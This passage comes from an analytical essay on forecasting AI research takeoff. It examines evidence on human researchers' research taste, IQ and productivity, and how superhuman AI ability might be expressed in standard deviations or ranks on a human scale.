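The 12 people also gave estimates for researchers at the 90th percentile, which allows a rough test of whether taste is lognormal. If it is, each SD should multiply taste by the same amount at every level. In the survey, the gain per SD from the 90th percentile to the top was almost the same as from the median to the top. The ratio of the two was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 and 0.95 if the best of 100. The group itself advises treating this with great caution.

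Both surveys deserve skepticism because they asked very few people, eight friends in one and twelve respondents in the other. Nobody has ever seen a company staffed entirely by copies of its best researcher. Hindsight is also a problem. People at an AI company know which colleagues backed the ideas that worked, and they will remember those colleagues as having good taste even if some of them were lucky. When a few hundred researchers choose which ideas to pursue, a handful will have an impressive record by chance.

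### Tests of research taste

One direct test suggests that researchers can struggle to tell which ideas will work without the benefit of hindsight. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), natural language processing researchers predicted which idea in each of 45 pairs had worked better. The pairs covered five topics, with five researchers assigned to each, and about two thirds of the researchers had published on their topic. The majority vote of each group of five was right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

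The paper also reports that the best researcher on each topic averaged 60.0% accuracy. "Best" here means whoever scored highest on those same few pairs. If five people guessed by tossing coins on nine pairs, the best of them would average 69%, so the result gives no sign that any of the 25 researchers were better at this than the others. It doesn't prove that they were all equally bad, because 45 pairs are too few to show modest differences. The test also covers only one part of taste, and a researcher who can't tell in advance which of two ideas will win may still be very good at designing a cheap experiment to find out.

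Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested that skill in *TasteVal*. They gave 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, eight open-ended problems in AI research, with at least two experts on each. Everyone had 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Instead of writing code, the experts described each experiment to an AI coding agent, which ran it and reported back, so weak programming skills were not a disadvantage. Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how little computing a person needs to reach a given score, so someone who reaches it with half the chip time counts as having twice the taste.

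This design could supply the ratio that forecasters have been guessing at. Jaffe and Sherburn say that until now forecasters had set their values for taste by expert judgement. They report a large variance among their experts, but they don't give a ratio of the best to the typical expert, because they built the test to compare AI with people and use only the best human attempt on each problem. With an average of three experts per problem, such a ratio wouldn't be very reliable anyway.

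The transcripts suggest what better taste consists of. The strongest experts used their first experiments to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. A researcher who skips this step can spend days building on a result that was only noise. None of the experts' final solutions contained a truly new component, and 72% combined known methods in a new way. On these problems, then, good taste was largely discipline that a supervisor could teach. The test didn't include choosing which problem to work on, which is where one would expect a genius to stand out most.

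### Why a hundredfold salary doesn't mean a hundredfold researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite salary differences as one reason for believing that researchers differ greatly. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the best-paid researchers at leading companies earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn around a million dollars a year. The best-paid may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher in AI.

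Epoch AI argues that pay would differ enormously even if the stars were only slightly better. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work can reach a very large market and that buyers can't make up for lower quality by buying more. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, or just over 1%, yet few people remember who came second. Two slower runners together could not have matched him. A plumber can serve only one customer at a time, so a slightly better plumber earns slightly more.

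Epoch AI thinks AI research meets both conditions. A single improvement to a model reaches almost a billion users at once, and companies can't replace a superstar with several lesser researchers because they lack the chips to test everyone's ideas. In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. If the company hires more very good researchers, they find the same two insights, so only the superstar finds the third. That third insight may be worth a fortune to a company racing its competitors, even though the superstar finds only one and a half times as many insights.

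The example depends on the very good researchers all finding the same two insights. If each had an independent 20% chance of learning something from each experiment, two of them together would average 3.6 insights, more than the superstar. Real colleagues' insights presumably overlap partly, since they have read the same papers but don't think identically. The example still shows how a company could sensibly pay ten or a hundred times as much for a modest difference in quality. Epoch AI concludes that the gap in quality may be much smaller than the gap in pay, but says it knows of no good way to measure researcher quality.

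Pay can also understate differences in output. Shockley compared salaries with output in the 1950s and found that a researcher had to produce 30% to 50% more to earn 10% more. At that rate, someone with ten times a colleague's output would have earned only about twice as much. Salaries at AI companies may instead exaggerate such differences, so pay is not a reliable measure of researchers' ability in either setting.

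### Ability and position

Companies pay star researchers partly for things that have little to do with skill. Epoch AI mentions that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and that many of them manage teams. They also decide what other people work on and can often get more chips for their own projects. These advantages raise their output, and a less able person in the same position would get much of the same benefit.

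The figure of 2.5 rests on the assumption that this influence is large. In a company of 1,000 researchers whose best member is 6.25 times as productive as the median one, if everyone's output just added up, the company would be only about 1.2 times as fast as an all-median one, because top researchers are rare. Raising everyone to the level of the best would then make the company about five times as fast as it is now. For the gain to be 2.5 instead, the existing staff must already be 2.5 times as fast as an all-median company. That could be true if a few excellent people set the direction for everyone. Critics of the AI Futures Project's newer model have objected that it leaves this influence out by taking a plain average of researchers' taste.

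Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, estimated how much star scientists contribute to their collaborators' work by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Because sudden deaths are unrelated to how well the collaborators were doing, any later change in the collaborators' work is probably due to the loss. Their output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The fall was largest among collaborators who worked on topics similar to the star's, and working in the same place mattered less, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas.

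A fall of 5% to 8% is real but small next to the 2.5-fold lift that Kokotajlo and Lifland's square root implies. The two aren't directly comparable, since the collaborators ran their own laboratories, while a research director at an AI company controls what hundreds of people do. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that a star more than doubles the output of everyone nearby.

Eminent scientists can also hold a field back. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined a larger set of deaths in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They found that after a star died, collaborators published less in the star's field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published markedly more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Part of a star's apparent lead therefore came from dominating a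 field in which others could have contributed, so a count of the star's own papers would overstate the star's ability.

The effect of access to chips is easier to estimate roughly. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an informal Twitter poll of 185 people on how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times. Six AI safety researchers gave a median of 1.18 for the same question, and said they would work at 0.6 times their usual speed with a tenth of the compute. On these figures, a researcher with ten times the chips of an equally skilled colleague could look up to twice as productive.

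This distinction matters for forecasts about AI. A company that trained an AI to have its best researcher's judgement could run as many copies as its computers allow, but it couldn't give every copy a larger share of the chips than the others or put each in charge of the whole research programme. If a top researcher is 4 times as productive as the median one, and a factor of 2 comes from chips and authority, each copy starts out twice as productive as the median researcher.

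## Can general intelligence be measured among researchers?

Computing power and authority inflate a star researcher's output, so an intelligence test seems like a fairer way to identify a genius. Test-takers all answer the same questions alone, and a research director gets no extra computing power.

The case for using a single score is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, such as defining words and picturing a rotated shape. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called the general factor, or *g*. It typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people on a set of tests, and narrower abilities and chance account for the rest. Nobody knows exactly why the pattern exists. The usual estimate of a person's *g* is an IQ score based on several kinds of test.

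### What an IQ score measures

IQ was originally a child's "mental age" divided by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 125. Modern tests use ranks instead. The publisher gives the test to a sample of people, ranks them by how many questions they got right, and converts each rank to a score on a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who beats 84% of people gets 115, and someone who beats 97.7% gets 130. The publisher chooses the bell shape, so it isn't evidence that intelligence itself follows a bell curve.

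An IQ score therefore gives a person's position among other people, not an amount of ability, and "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on this scale. An IQ of 150 is twice an IQ of 75, but if the publisher had set the average at 500 and the SD at 100, the same two people would have scored 833 and 333, a ratio of 2.5. Neither ratio measures how their abilities compare. Equal gaps in score may not be equal gaps in ability either, because nobody has shown that going from 145 to 160 takes the same amount of extra ability as going from 100 to 115.

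### Why scores become unreliable at the top

A test can separate people only if it has questions that some of them get wrong. Most tests have few questions hard enough for the top 1%, and everyone who answers every question correctly gets the same highest score. The physicist Richard Feynman reportedly scored only 124 on an IQ test at school, although he later got the top score in the country in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In *Annals of psychometry* (2008), a blog post, the physicist Steve Hsu guesses that Feynman's school test stopped at about 135, so that a perfect mathematical score and a verbal score of 115 would have averaged about 124.

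Adding harder questions to a test doesn't supply the norms needed to interpret high scores. To turn a number of correct answers into a rank, the publisher has to compare it with the scores of people of similar ability, and a sample of ordinary size contains hardly any.

| IQ | How rare the score should be | Expected number at or above it in a sample of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 46 |
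| 145 | 1 in 740 | 3 |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.06 |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.0006 |

An IQ score of 160 or more is usually an extrapolation from people who scored much lower. The score also depends on the test's scale, since the top person in 10,000 has an IQ of about 156 on a test with a standard deviation of 15, but about 160 on older tests with a standard deviation of 16.

Chance also makes high ability hard to measure. Even on a good test, where people's scores on two versions correlate at 0.9, those who score 160 on one version will average about 154 on the other, because people with extreme scores have usually had some luck as well. Near the top, only a few hard questions separate people, so one careless mistake can lower a score by several points.

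### Range restriction

Even a perfectly accurate test might predict little inside an AI company, because the company has already hired people who would score high on it. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Let r be the correlation between intelligence and research output in the whole population, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Let u be the SD of intelligence among researchers divided by its SD in the population. The correlation among researchers is then

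$$r_{\text{researchers}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

When intelligence and output are both measured in population SDs, each extra SD of intelligence adds r SDs of output on average. Everything else that affects output, such as drive or luck, adds a variance of 1 − r². Among researchers, intelligence has an SD of only u, so it adds r²u² to the variance of output, while the other factors still add 1 − r². The correlation among researchers is the SD that intelligence contributes to output, ru, divided by the total SD of output.

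If r is 0.5 and researchers' spread is 0.4 of the population's, the numerator is 0.2, the denominator is 0.89, and the correlation falls to about 0.22. Intelligence would account for 25% of the differences in output in the population but only 5% among researchers. A company that tested 50 of its researchers would have roughly a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant relation between intelligence and output.

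In this example, 15 extra IQ points still raise expected output by half a population SD. But the researchers' spread in IQ is only 0.4 of the population's, an SD of 6 points, so few colleagues differ by 15 points, while they differ in drive and luck as much as other people do. A manager could therefore be right that the cleverest people on the team aren't the most productive, but wrong to conclude that intelligence is irrelevant to the work.

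Range restriction complicates the debate over university admissions tests. Petersen, Erenrich and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion*, gave the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) a "low mark" for predicting which science and engineering students would finish a doctorate. Most American universities relied heavily on GRE scores to choose those students, so applicants with low scores were largely missing from the comparison. Those admitted despite a low score presumably had something else in their favour, such as research experience, which would weaken the correlation between scores and completion further than the formula predicts.

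But the formula doesn't show that the correlation in the population is high. The 0.5 above is an assumption that would be hard to check, because most people never do research. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, cite a pooled analysis that found a correlation of only 0.19 between mental ability and creative achievement in science. Most of the studies it pooled asked people to report their own achievements in a questionnaire, which probably lowers the figure. If 0.19 were right for the population, the correlation among researchers would be about 0.08, too small for any one company to detect.

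### Testing eminent scientists

To try to get around the shortage of hard questions, the psychologist Anne Roe made her own tests. For *The Making of a Scientist*, she studied 64 men whom panels of experts in each field had picked as among the most eminent researchers in the United States (Roe, 1952). They were 20 biologists, 22 physicists and 22 social scientists. *Roe's scientists* (2013) lists Linus Pauling, Julian Schwinger and Luis Alvarez among them, all of whom later won Nobel Prizes.

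Roe took difficult verbal, spatial and mathematical problems from the organisation that runs the SAT, the American university entrance test. Doctoral students at Columbia University's Teachers College took both her tests and ordinary IQ tests, which let her convert the scientists' results into IQ scores. Hsu gives these results:

| Test | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 121 | 166 | 177 |
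| Spatial | 123 | 137 | 164 |
| Mathematical (physicists excluded) | 128 | 154 | 194 |

Roe left the physicists out of the mathematical test because it was too easy for them. Some of the scientists also found the verbal test too easy, so the verbal score of 177 may be too low.

Hsu uses these scores to argue against the *threshold hypothesis*, the idea that more intelligence no longer helps above some IQ, often put at 120. He puts the average IQ of people with science doctorates at roughly 130. He reasons that if intelligence made no difference above that level, eminent scientists should score about 130 too, but their median verbal and mathematical scores are much higher.

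The direction of this result is believable, but the scores are too high to be. Two geneticists and a psychologist each solved 27 of the 30 mathematical problems, which gave them the score of 194. On a normal curve, only about one person in 5 billion should score that high. The world had about 2.5 billion people at the time, yet Roe found three among 42. The doctoral students at a teachers' college probably included few strong mathematicians, so the conversion had to extrapolate far beyond the range they could represent. The verbal scores may be inflated in the same way.

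Requiring a very high score on every test would have excluded some of the country's best scientists. Two experimental physicists had verbal IQs in the 120s, and about one person in 12 scores above 121. The median spatial score was only 7 points above Hsu's figure for science doctorates, although spatial scores fall with age and most of these men were in their mid-forties or older.

Roe's subjects also showed little of the pattern that defines *g*, which is positive correlation among scores on different mental tests. In *Psychological Tests of Research Scientists* (1951), she reported that only the verbal and spatial scores correlated significantly with each other. Either range restriction or the small sample would produce this result. Whatever the cause, a single overall score would have been a poor summary of these men's abilities.

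### The Nobel laureates Terman turned away

Roe tested scientists who were already successful, so her results can't show how many people with equally high scores achieved nothing special. The psychologist Lewis Terman started with high scorers instead. In 1921 he began looking for Californian children with IQs of about 140 or more, and he and his successors followed 1,528 of them into middle age and beyond.

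Terman tested two boys who went on to win the Nobel Prize in physics and rejected both because their scores, in the mid-130s, were too low. One was Alvarez, then about 10, whom Roe's experts later counted among the country's most eminent scientists. The other was William Shockley, who later compared scientists' publication rates. None of the children Terman accepted won a Nobel Prize, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

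The neuroscientist Nancy Andreasen, in *A Journey into Chaos*, uses Terman's study to argue that high intelligence and creativity are different, and that people confuse them because they call both "genius". She may be right, but two Nobel laureates rejected by the study are weak evidence. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, attribute the study's failure to select them to the rarity of Nobel Prizes and Terman's high IQ cutoff.

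A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that one person in 500,000 wins a Nobel Prize in science, and that children above Terman's cutoff are 100 times as likely to win one as the average person. His 1,528 children would then produce 0.3 laureates on average, with a 74% chance of producing none. About five times as many people score between 130 and 140 as score above 140, so many laureates could come from just below the cutoff even if each person there had a smaller chance. A boy who scored 135 might have scored 140 on another day.

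Terman's study shows that an intelligence-test cutoff is a bad way to find particular geniuses, since his cutoff excluded one of the future inventors of the transistor. It doesn't show that intelligence is unimportant to science.

### Differences within the top 1%

The best evidence on whether extra ability still helps people who are already very able comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. The psychologist Julian Stanley founded it in 1971, and it has followed over 5,000 people. Researchers found most of them by giving the SAT, a test for students about to leave school, to children of 12 or 13. The test was hard enough at that age to show differences between them. By 17 or 18, nearly all of them would have reached the top of such tests, and their scores would no longer have shown those differences.

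*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes a study that divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by test score and compared them more than 25 years after they took the test. Even the lowest quarter had far higher rates of doctorates, patents and publications than the general population, and the top quarter's rates were higher still. *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?* (2025), from the test publisher RIOT IQ, lists the differences between the top and bottom quarters as 3.56 for doctorates, 3.01 for patents and 4.55 to 4.97 for publications.

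RIOT IQ says the top quarter was this many "times more likely" to succeed than the bottom quarter, but the figures are odds ratios. If 30% of the bottom quarter earned doctorates, their odds were 30 to 70. Multiplying those odds by 3.56 gives a rate of about 60% for the top quarter, which is only twice as high. Odds ratios are closer to ratios of rates when an achievement is rare. If 5% of the bottom quarter had patents, an odds ratio of 3.01 would mean that about 14% of the top quarter did, which is nearly three times the rate.

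Part of this advantage might come from better degrees, because high scorers get into more selective programmes. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared people with the same highest degree in a sample of 1,586, again all in the top 1%. Among holders of bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees alike, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the mathematics score from age 13. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold above which greater ability stops mattering, and Wai and Brown also find little consistent evidence for one.

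Most people with extremely high scores still don't become notable researchers or inventors. Lubinski and Benbow report on 320 participants who were in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. By mid-career, 44% had a doctorate and 15% had a patent, compared with under 2% and 1% of the general population. But 76% had no peer-reviewed publication. Many had chosen other careers, and one of them advised an American president on national policy.

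These people's achievements also depended on their particular strengths. Another group of 563 participants took tests of spatial ability as well as the SAT. By age 48, those who had patents but no publications tended to have been better at spatial than verbal reasoning as teenagers, while those who published in the humanities or social sciences tended to have been better at verbal reasoning. Mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variance in which kind of creative work people produced, and adding spatial scores raised this to 18%. A single IQ score doesn't show these differences, and spatial ability seems especially relevant to engineers.

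### Opportunity, motivation and selection

Critics reply that a score at 13 partly reflects the help a child has already had and affects how much help the child gets next. Wai and Brown, who specialise in measuring mental ability, largely accept this. They describe all such abilities as developed through education and warn that talented children from poor families often lack the chance to develop theirs. Among talented students in the Precocious Youth study, those who had more opportunities in science and mathematics before university later earned more doctorates, patents and university tenure, even after researchers partly adjusted for mathematical ability.

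The study itself provided some of this help. According to Nature (2016), Stanley wanted to nurture these children's intellects and improve their chances of changing the world as well as observe them. If the highest scorers got more attention as a result, some of their later success is due to that attention. Comparing people with the same degree doesn't rule this out, because two people with doctorates may have had very different teachers and laboratories.

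Motivation matters too. Wai and Brown describe a 25-year follow-up of students from top American graduate programmes in science and engineering. Those who became leaders in their fields, such as full professors at top research universities, worked longer hours than those who didn't. Early in graduate school, they had already differed from the others in interests, values and personality, and IQ tests don't measure any of these things.

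Another difficulty is how the scientists were selected. Roe chose people because they had succeeded, so she had no comparison group of unsuccessful scientists who took the same tests. Universities also use test scores in admissions, and famous universities offer good supervisors and contacts. High scores among eminent scientists could therefore mean that intelligence helps people do science, or that it helps them get into places where others do science well. It's probably both, but we can't tell from these studies how much each contributes. SMPY's *Study Updates* (2026) announces a new survey that should add evidence. It will start in January 2027 and cover the people the study identified in the 1970s.

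### What an IQ-based definition could support

A forecaster could reasonably use IQ to estimate the odds that someone will produce patents and papers. People in the top 1% of reasoning ability are much more likely than others to do so, and the odds keep rising with ability within that 1%. If all one knew about two job applicants was their scores on a hard enough test, it would make sense to prefer the applicant with the higher score.

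If a forecaster defined a "genius engineer" as anyone in the top 1 in 10,000 on an IQ test, about 800,000 people worldwide would qualify. Many of them would never have written a program, and some of the best engineers at AI companies would presumably not qualify. The scores would also be a poor way to distinguish among those who did, because they are least reliable at that level. An AI's score on the same test would be harder still to interpret, since the links between test scores and achievement come from studies of people.

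Above all, forecasters can't use IQ to measure L, the research labour in their models, because IQ ranks people without showing how many ordinary researchers each one equals. They could estimate how much output rises with each standard deviation of IQ, but they would need data on researchers' output, which they could use to compare the researchers directly.

Research output is closer to what the models need because it reflects everything that makes someone productive, such as persistence and good judgement about experiments, whether or not anyone has a test for it. It can also have a real zero and meaningful ratios. If one engineer makes a training method 20% more efficient in the time a colleague with the same chips needs to make it 10% more efficient, the first can reasonably be called about twice as productive on that task. Luck makes any single result unreliable but tends to even out over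 many projects. Differences in chips and authority remain, so a fair comparison has to give both people the same resources, as *TasteVal* did.

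## How can an ability above the best human be expressed on a human scale?

Takeoff starts at about the human level, so takeoff models mostly describe AI that no person can match. Forecasters still put such AI on a human scale because they have some data on how much researchers differ, but none on researchers better than the best human. They therefore have to extend the scale beyond the best human researcher.

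In a June 2025 post for Redwood Research, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares measuring ability by rank among professionals with measuring it in standard deviations (SDs). He asks what a company gains when better algorithms multiply its effective compute by ten. The company could run more copies of its AI, run them faster or make them more capable. Greenblatt guesses that one feasible mix is 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a rise in ability, which he expresses as either a 20-fold improvement in rank or about 1.2 SD.

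### Ranks on imaginary Earths

A software engineer who goes from 1,000th best in the world to 100th has improved tenfold in rank, and going from 100th to 10th is another tenfold improvement. Greenblatt treats such steps as roughly equal for an AI, at least after it reaches the top quarter of the profession.

No one ranks above the best human engineer, so he extends the scale by imagining more people. If there were ten Earths, each with its own engineers, the best engineer on all ten would probably be better than the best on ours. On this scale, an AI as good as that person counts as a tenfold improvement on first place, and one as good as the best engineer on 1,000 Earths counts as a thousandfold improvement.

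Ranking people only requires putting them in order, but the order doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose each Earth has 2 million engineers. The best engineer across ten Earths would typically produce ten times as much as the best on one if output follows Lotka's law, but only about 20% more if output is lognormal and each standard deviation multiplies it by 1.5.

### Standard deviations within a profession

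Greenblatt prefers standard deviations (SDs), assuming that ability in a profession follows a normal curve. For a profession of 2 million people, SDs correspond to ranks as follows.

| SDs above the median | Rank | Improvement in rank from the last SD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317,000th | 3 times |
| 2 | 45,500th | 7 times |
| 3 | 2,700th | 17 times |
| 4 | 63rd | 43 times |
| 5 | Best of about 2 Earths | 110 times |
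| 6 | Best of about 500 Earths | 290 times |
| 7 | Best of about 400,000 Earths | 770 times |

The improvements in the last column keep growing because of the shape of the normal curve's tail. Far above the median, the share of people who are more than s SDs above it shrinks roughly like this:

$$\text{share above } s \;\sim\; e^{-s^2/2}$$

Because s is squared, each additional SD divides the share by a larger number. On the rank scale, a tenfold gain in effective compute always divides the share by 20. The two rates agree only for an AI at about the top 7% of the profession, which a gain of 1.2 SD moves to the top 0.3%. For an AI in 63rd place, the same gain improves its rank 300-fold.

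Greenblatt's median estimate is that a company's effective compute will grow by six factors of ten, or a millionfold, in the first year after AI fully automates its research. He assumes that the AI starts about as good as the 10th-best human at AI research and the 100th-best in similar professions. The two scales give the following results for one of those other professions.

| | By rank | By SDs |
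|---|---|---|
| Start | 100th best | 1 SD below the best |
| Gain | 64 million times | 7.2 SD |
| End | Best of 640,000 Earths | Best of several billion trillion Earths |
| Lead over the best human | About 2 SD | About 6 SD |

The best of 2 million people is about 5 SD above the median. Measured in SDs, the AI ends up further above the best professional than that professional is above an ordinary one. Measured by rank, its lead is less than half that distance. Greenblatt suspects that the SD scale predicts overly fast progress around the level of the top humans, judging by how long AI has taken to get through that range in the past. He suspects that ranks may work better there, but thinks they predict overly slow progress further up.

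### Where the rate of 1.2 SD comes from

The evidence for this rate comes from models that OpenAI released between 2022 and 2025. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt converts the exam percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into SDs and compares them. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.2 on the American law school entrance test, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, and 1.9 on a calculus exam. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which gives roughly 1 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute. Three later models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each did about 1 SD better than the one before in programming contests and in a mathematics contest for school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks the previous step was probably similar.

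All of these models were still within the human range, so their scores can't show whether the rate continues above it. The SDs are also for students and contest entrants. Greenblatt admits that mixing these with SDs for professionals is messy, though he doubts it matters much compared with the other errors.

Greenblatt gets higher rates from two other comparisons. People whose brains are 1 SD larger than average, or about 12% larger, have IQs about 0.3 SD higher. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 steps of 12%, which would add 6 SD of IQ, or as little as 3 if one matches brain size to computing power differently. Healthy adults' brains don't differ by nearly a factor of ten, so this extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the observed range. He gives it little weight but lets it raise his estimate somewhat.

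The other comparison uses AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to above the best. That is a gain of perhaps 1.9 SD for less than three times the compute, or about 4 SD per tenfold increase in compute. But comparing two points in the same run can make progress look too fast, and a larger version of the program seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels.

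The AI Futures Project also needs to estimate how quickly AI moves up the human scale in research taste. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, says the group looks at how fast AI passed through the human range in other fields. The median values in its December 2025 model imply that a tenfold gain in effective compute multiplies taste by about 1.8. If each SD multiplies taste by 1.5, that is a gain of between 1.3 and 1.4 SD, close to Greenblatt's figure. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Lifland commented on Greenblatt's draft and both estimates rely on past progress within the human range.

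### Twice the gap between the median and the best

To define the Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR), the AI Futures Project turns the distance between ordinary and excellent people into a unit:

$$s_{\text{SIAR}} - s_{\text{top}} = 2\,(s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

Each s is a position in standard deviations (SDs) from the median researcher. To find an AI's position, one imagines an unlimited supply of researchers like those at the company, for example from parallel Earths, and works out what percentage of them the AI would beat. A normal curve then converts the percentage into SDs. A Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) has to be three times as many SDs above the median as the top researcher. It also has to meet the same limits on compute as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and be able to replace the company's coders.

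How far the top researcher is above the median depends on how many colleagues they have. The best of 1,000 is about 3.1 SD above the median, but the best of 100 is only about 2.3 SD above it. The table converts SDs into taste at the group's rate, a 3.7-fold increase for every 3.1 SD.

| | Company of 100 | Company of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top researcher | 2.3 SD | 3.1 SD |
| Top researcher's taste | 2.7 times the median | 3.7 times the median |
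| SIAR | 7.0 SD | 9.3 SD |
| SIAR's taste | 19 times the median | 51 times the median |
| Researchers needed to find one as good | About 700 billion | About 100 billion billion |

Suppose the smaller company hired 900 more people with the same range of ability as its existing staff. Its median researcher would be no better, but the standard for a SIAR would rise from 19 times the median researcher's taste to 51 times. An AI with 30 times the median researcher's taste would no longer meet the standard after the hiring.

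The "gap" needs to be defined as carefully as the population. In their April 2025 version, Kokotajlo and Lifland measured it in the logarithm of skill, which gives the same answer as SDs if skill is lognormal. Subtracting the levels of taste directly gives a very different answer. At the larger company, the top researcher has 3.7 times the median's taste, a lead of 2.7. Adding twice that lead, 5.4, to the top researcher's level would put the SIAR at 9.1 times the median instead of 51. When Lifland summarises the parallel rule for superintelligence on AXRP, he says only that one gap must be two times bigger than the other, which could refer to either measure.

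Greenblatt uses the same gap to convert time into ability. He supposes that AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its few best researchers, and that automated research then makes five years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The AI would move up by another two and a half gaps in that year, more than the two needed for a SIAR. In the broader field of 2 million people, he puts the median employee at 1.5 SD and the best few at 4.5 SD. One gap is therefore 3 SD and two and a half are 7.5 SD, close to the 7.2 SD he gets from effective compute.

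This calculation counts some of the acceleration twice if AI was already speeding up research while it crossed the first gap. In another of Greenblatt's examples, AI crosses that gap in one year at three times the old pace, so the gap equals three years of ordinary progress. Five more years of ordinary progress then cover only 1.7 gaps, which is not enough to reach a SIAR. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate how long human researchers would need to get from SAR to SIAR without AI or more chips. Their median was 19 years, with an 80% range from 2.3 to 380 years.

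### Training everyone who took the SAT

The AI Futures Project extends the rule from AI research to nearly all remote work. To count as artificial superintelligence, an AI must automate 95% of American remote jobs, the same share required of a TED-AI, but its ability must exceed the best human's by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

Comparing people within each real profession would set a different standard for every job. The best of 300 specialists is about 2.7 SD above their median, so a superintelligence would have to reach about 8 SD. In a profession of 2 million, the best is at about 4.9 SD, and a superintelligence would need 14.7. In a profession that admits only very able people, the median member is already close to the best, so an AI could pass with a smaller lead.

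The AI Futures Project therefore imagines that everyone who took the SAT had trained professionally for the job, and uses the median of that group. This gives every job the same number of people with the same range of talent. About 2 million students take the SAT each year. If the definition means one year's test-takers, the superintelligence has to be 14.7 SD above the median at every job.

But nobody can observe this median. Most people who take the SAT would presumably make weak chip designers even after full training, so the hypothetical median designer is worse than the actual median designer and further from the best. The April 2025 definition used the actual median professional in each field, which is easier to check but varies with the field's size and selectivity.

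### How far the curve can be trusted

Greenblatt thinks that human variation reaches its limit around 7 to 9 SD above the median, at least without aggressive genetic engineering. A SIAR at a company of 1,000 would be just beyond that limit, and the AI in his own example, at about 11 SD, well beyond it. If so, no number of extra Earths would produce a human equal to either, because human brains have physical limits. Greenblatt accepts this but replies that the SDs can stand for whatever underlying quality makes some people better than others, and an AI could have more of that quality than any human brain could.

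That is a reasonable way to keep the scale, but positions on it no longer correspond to real frequencies. Height shows how far extremes can depart from a normal curve. American men average about 175 cm, with an SD of roughly 7 cm, and the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, measured 272 cm. He was almost 14 SD above average, and if height followed a normal curve, nobody that tall would ever have lived. He grew so tall because of an overactive pituitary gland, which is not why most tall men are tall. An AI's ability also has different causes from a person's, so its position on the human curve may be a poor measure of how hard that level is to reach.

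Extra ability may also stop improving results. In noughts and crosses, a child who knows the right moves never loses, so a superintelligence could do no better against a competent opponent. For less trivial work, Greenblatt suggests comparing the best people with those who are merely good, perhaps 2 SD above average. In AI research the best seem to be far ahead, so he expects ability beyond theirs to keep improving results for a while. But he is extrapolating over a greater distance than the whole range from the median human to the best, and he thinks it plausible that the benefit of extra ability falls sharply slightly above the human range.

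The advantage from taste in particular is limited on any single problem. If a median researcher needs 20 experiments to solve a problem that can't be solved by thought alone, an AI with perfect judgement still needs at least one. If the experiments are of equal size, its advantage on that problem is at most a factor of 20. A factor of 51 is possible only on problems where the median researcher needs the compute of at least 51 such experiments.

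Lifland agrees on the AXRP podcast that research taste has a limit, and the AI Futures Project builds one into its model, so taste doesn't keep multiplying at the same rate forever. The group reports that these limits slow the takeoff to superintelligence somewhat but usually don't change it greatly. That result depends on where the model sets the limit, and nobody has data on researchers anywhere near it.

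Go is the best example on the other side, because Go programs kept improving long after they had passed every human. Greenblatt guesses that a Go program trained with as much compute as a large language model would be three to eight tenfold gains above the point at which AI first beat the best player. He is confident that it would easily beat the best human from a billion Earths. If each gain multiplies the number of Earths by 20, the rank scale puts the program level with the best human from 8,000 Earths after three gains and from 26 billion after eight. His claim therefore counts against the rank scale only if the true number of gains is below about seven. His stronger point is that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a human who could win.

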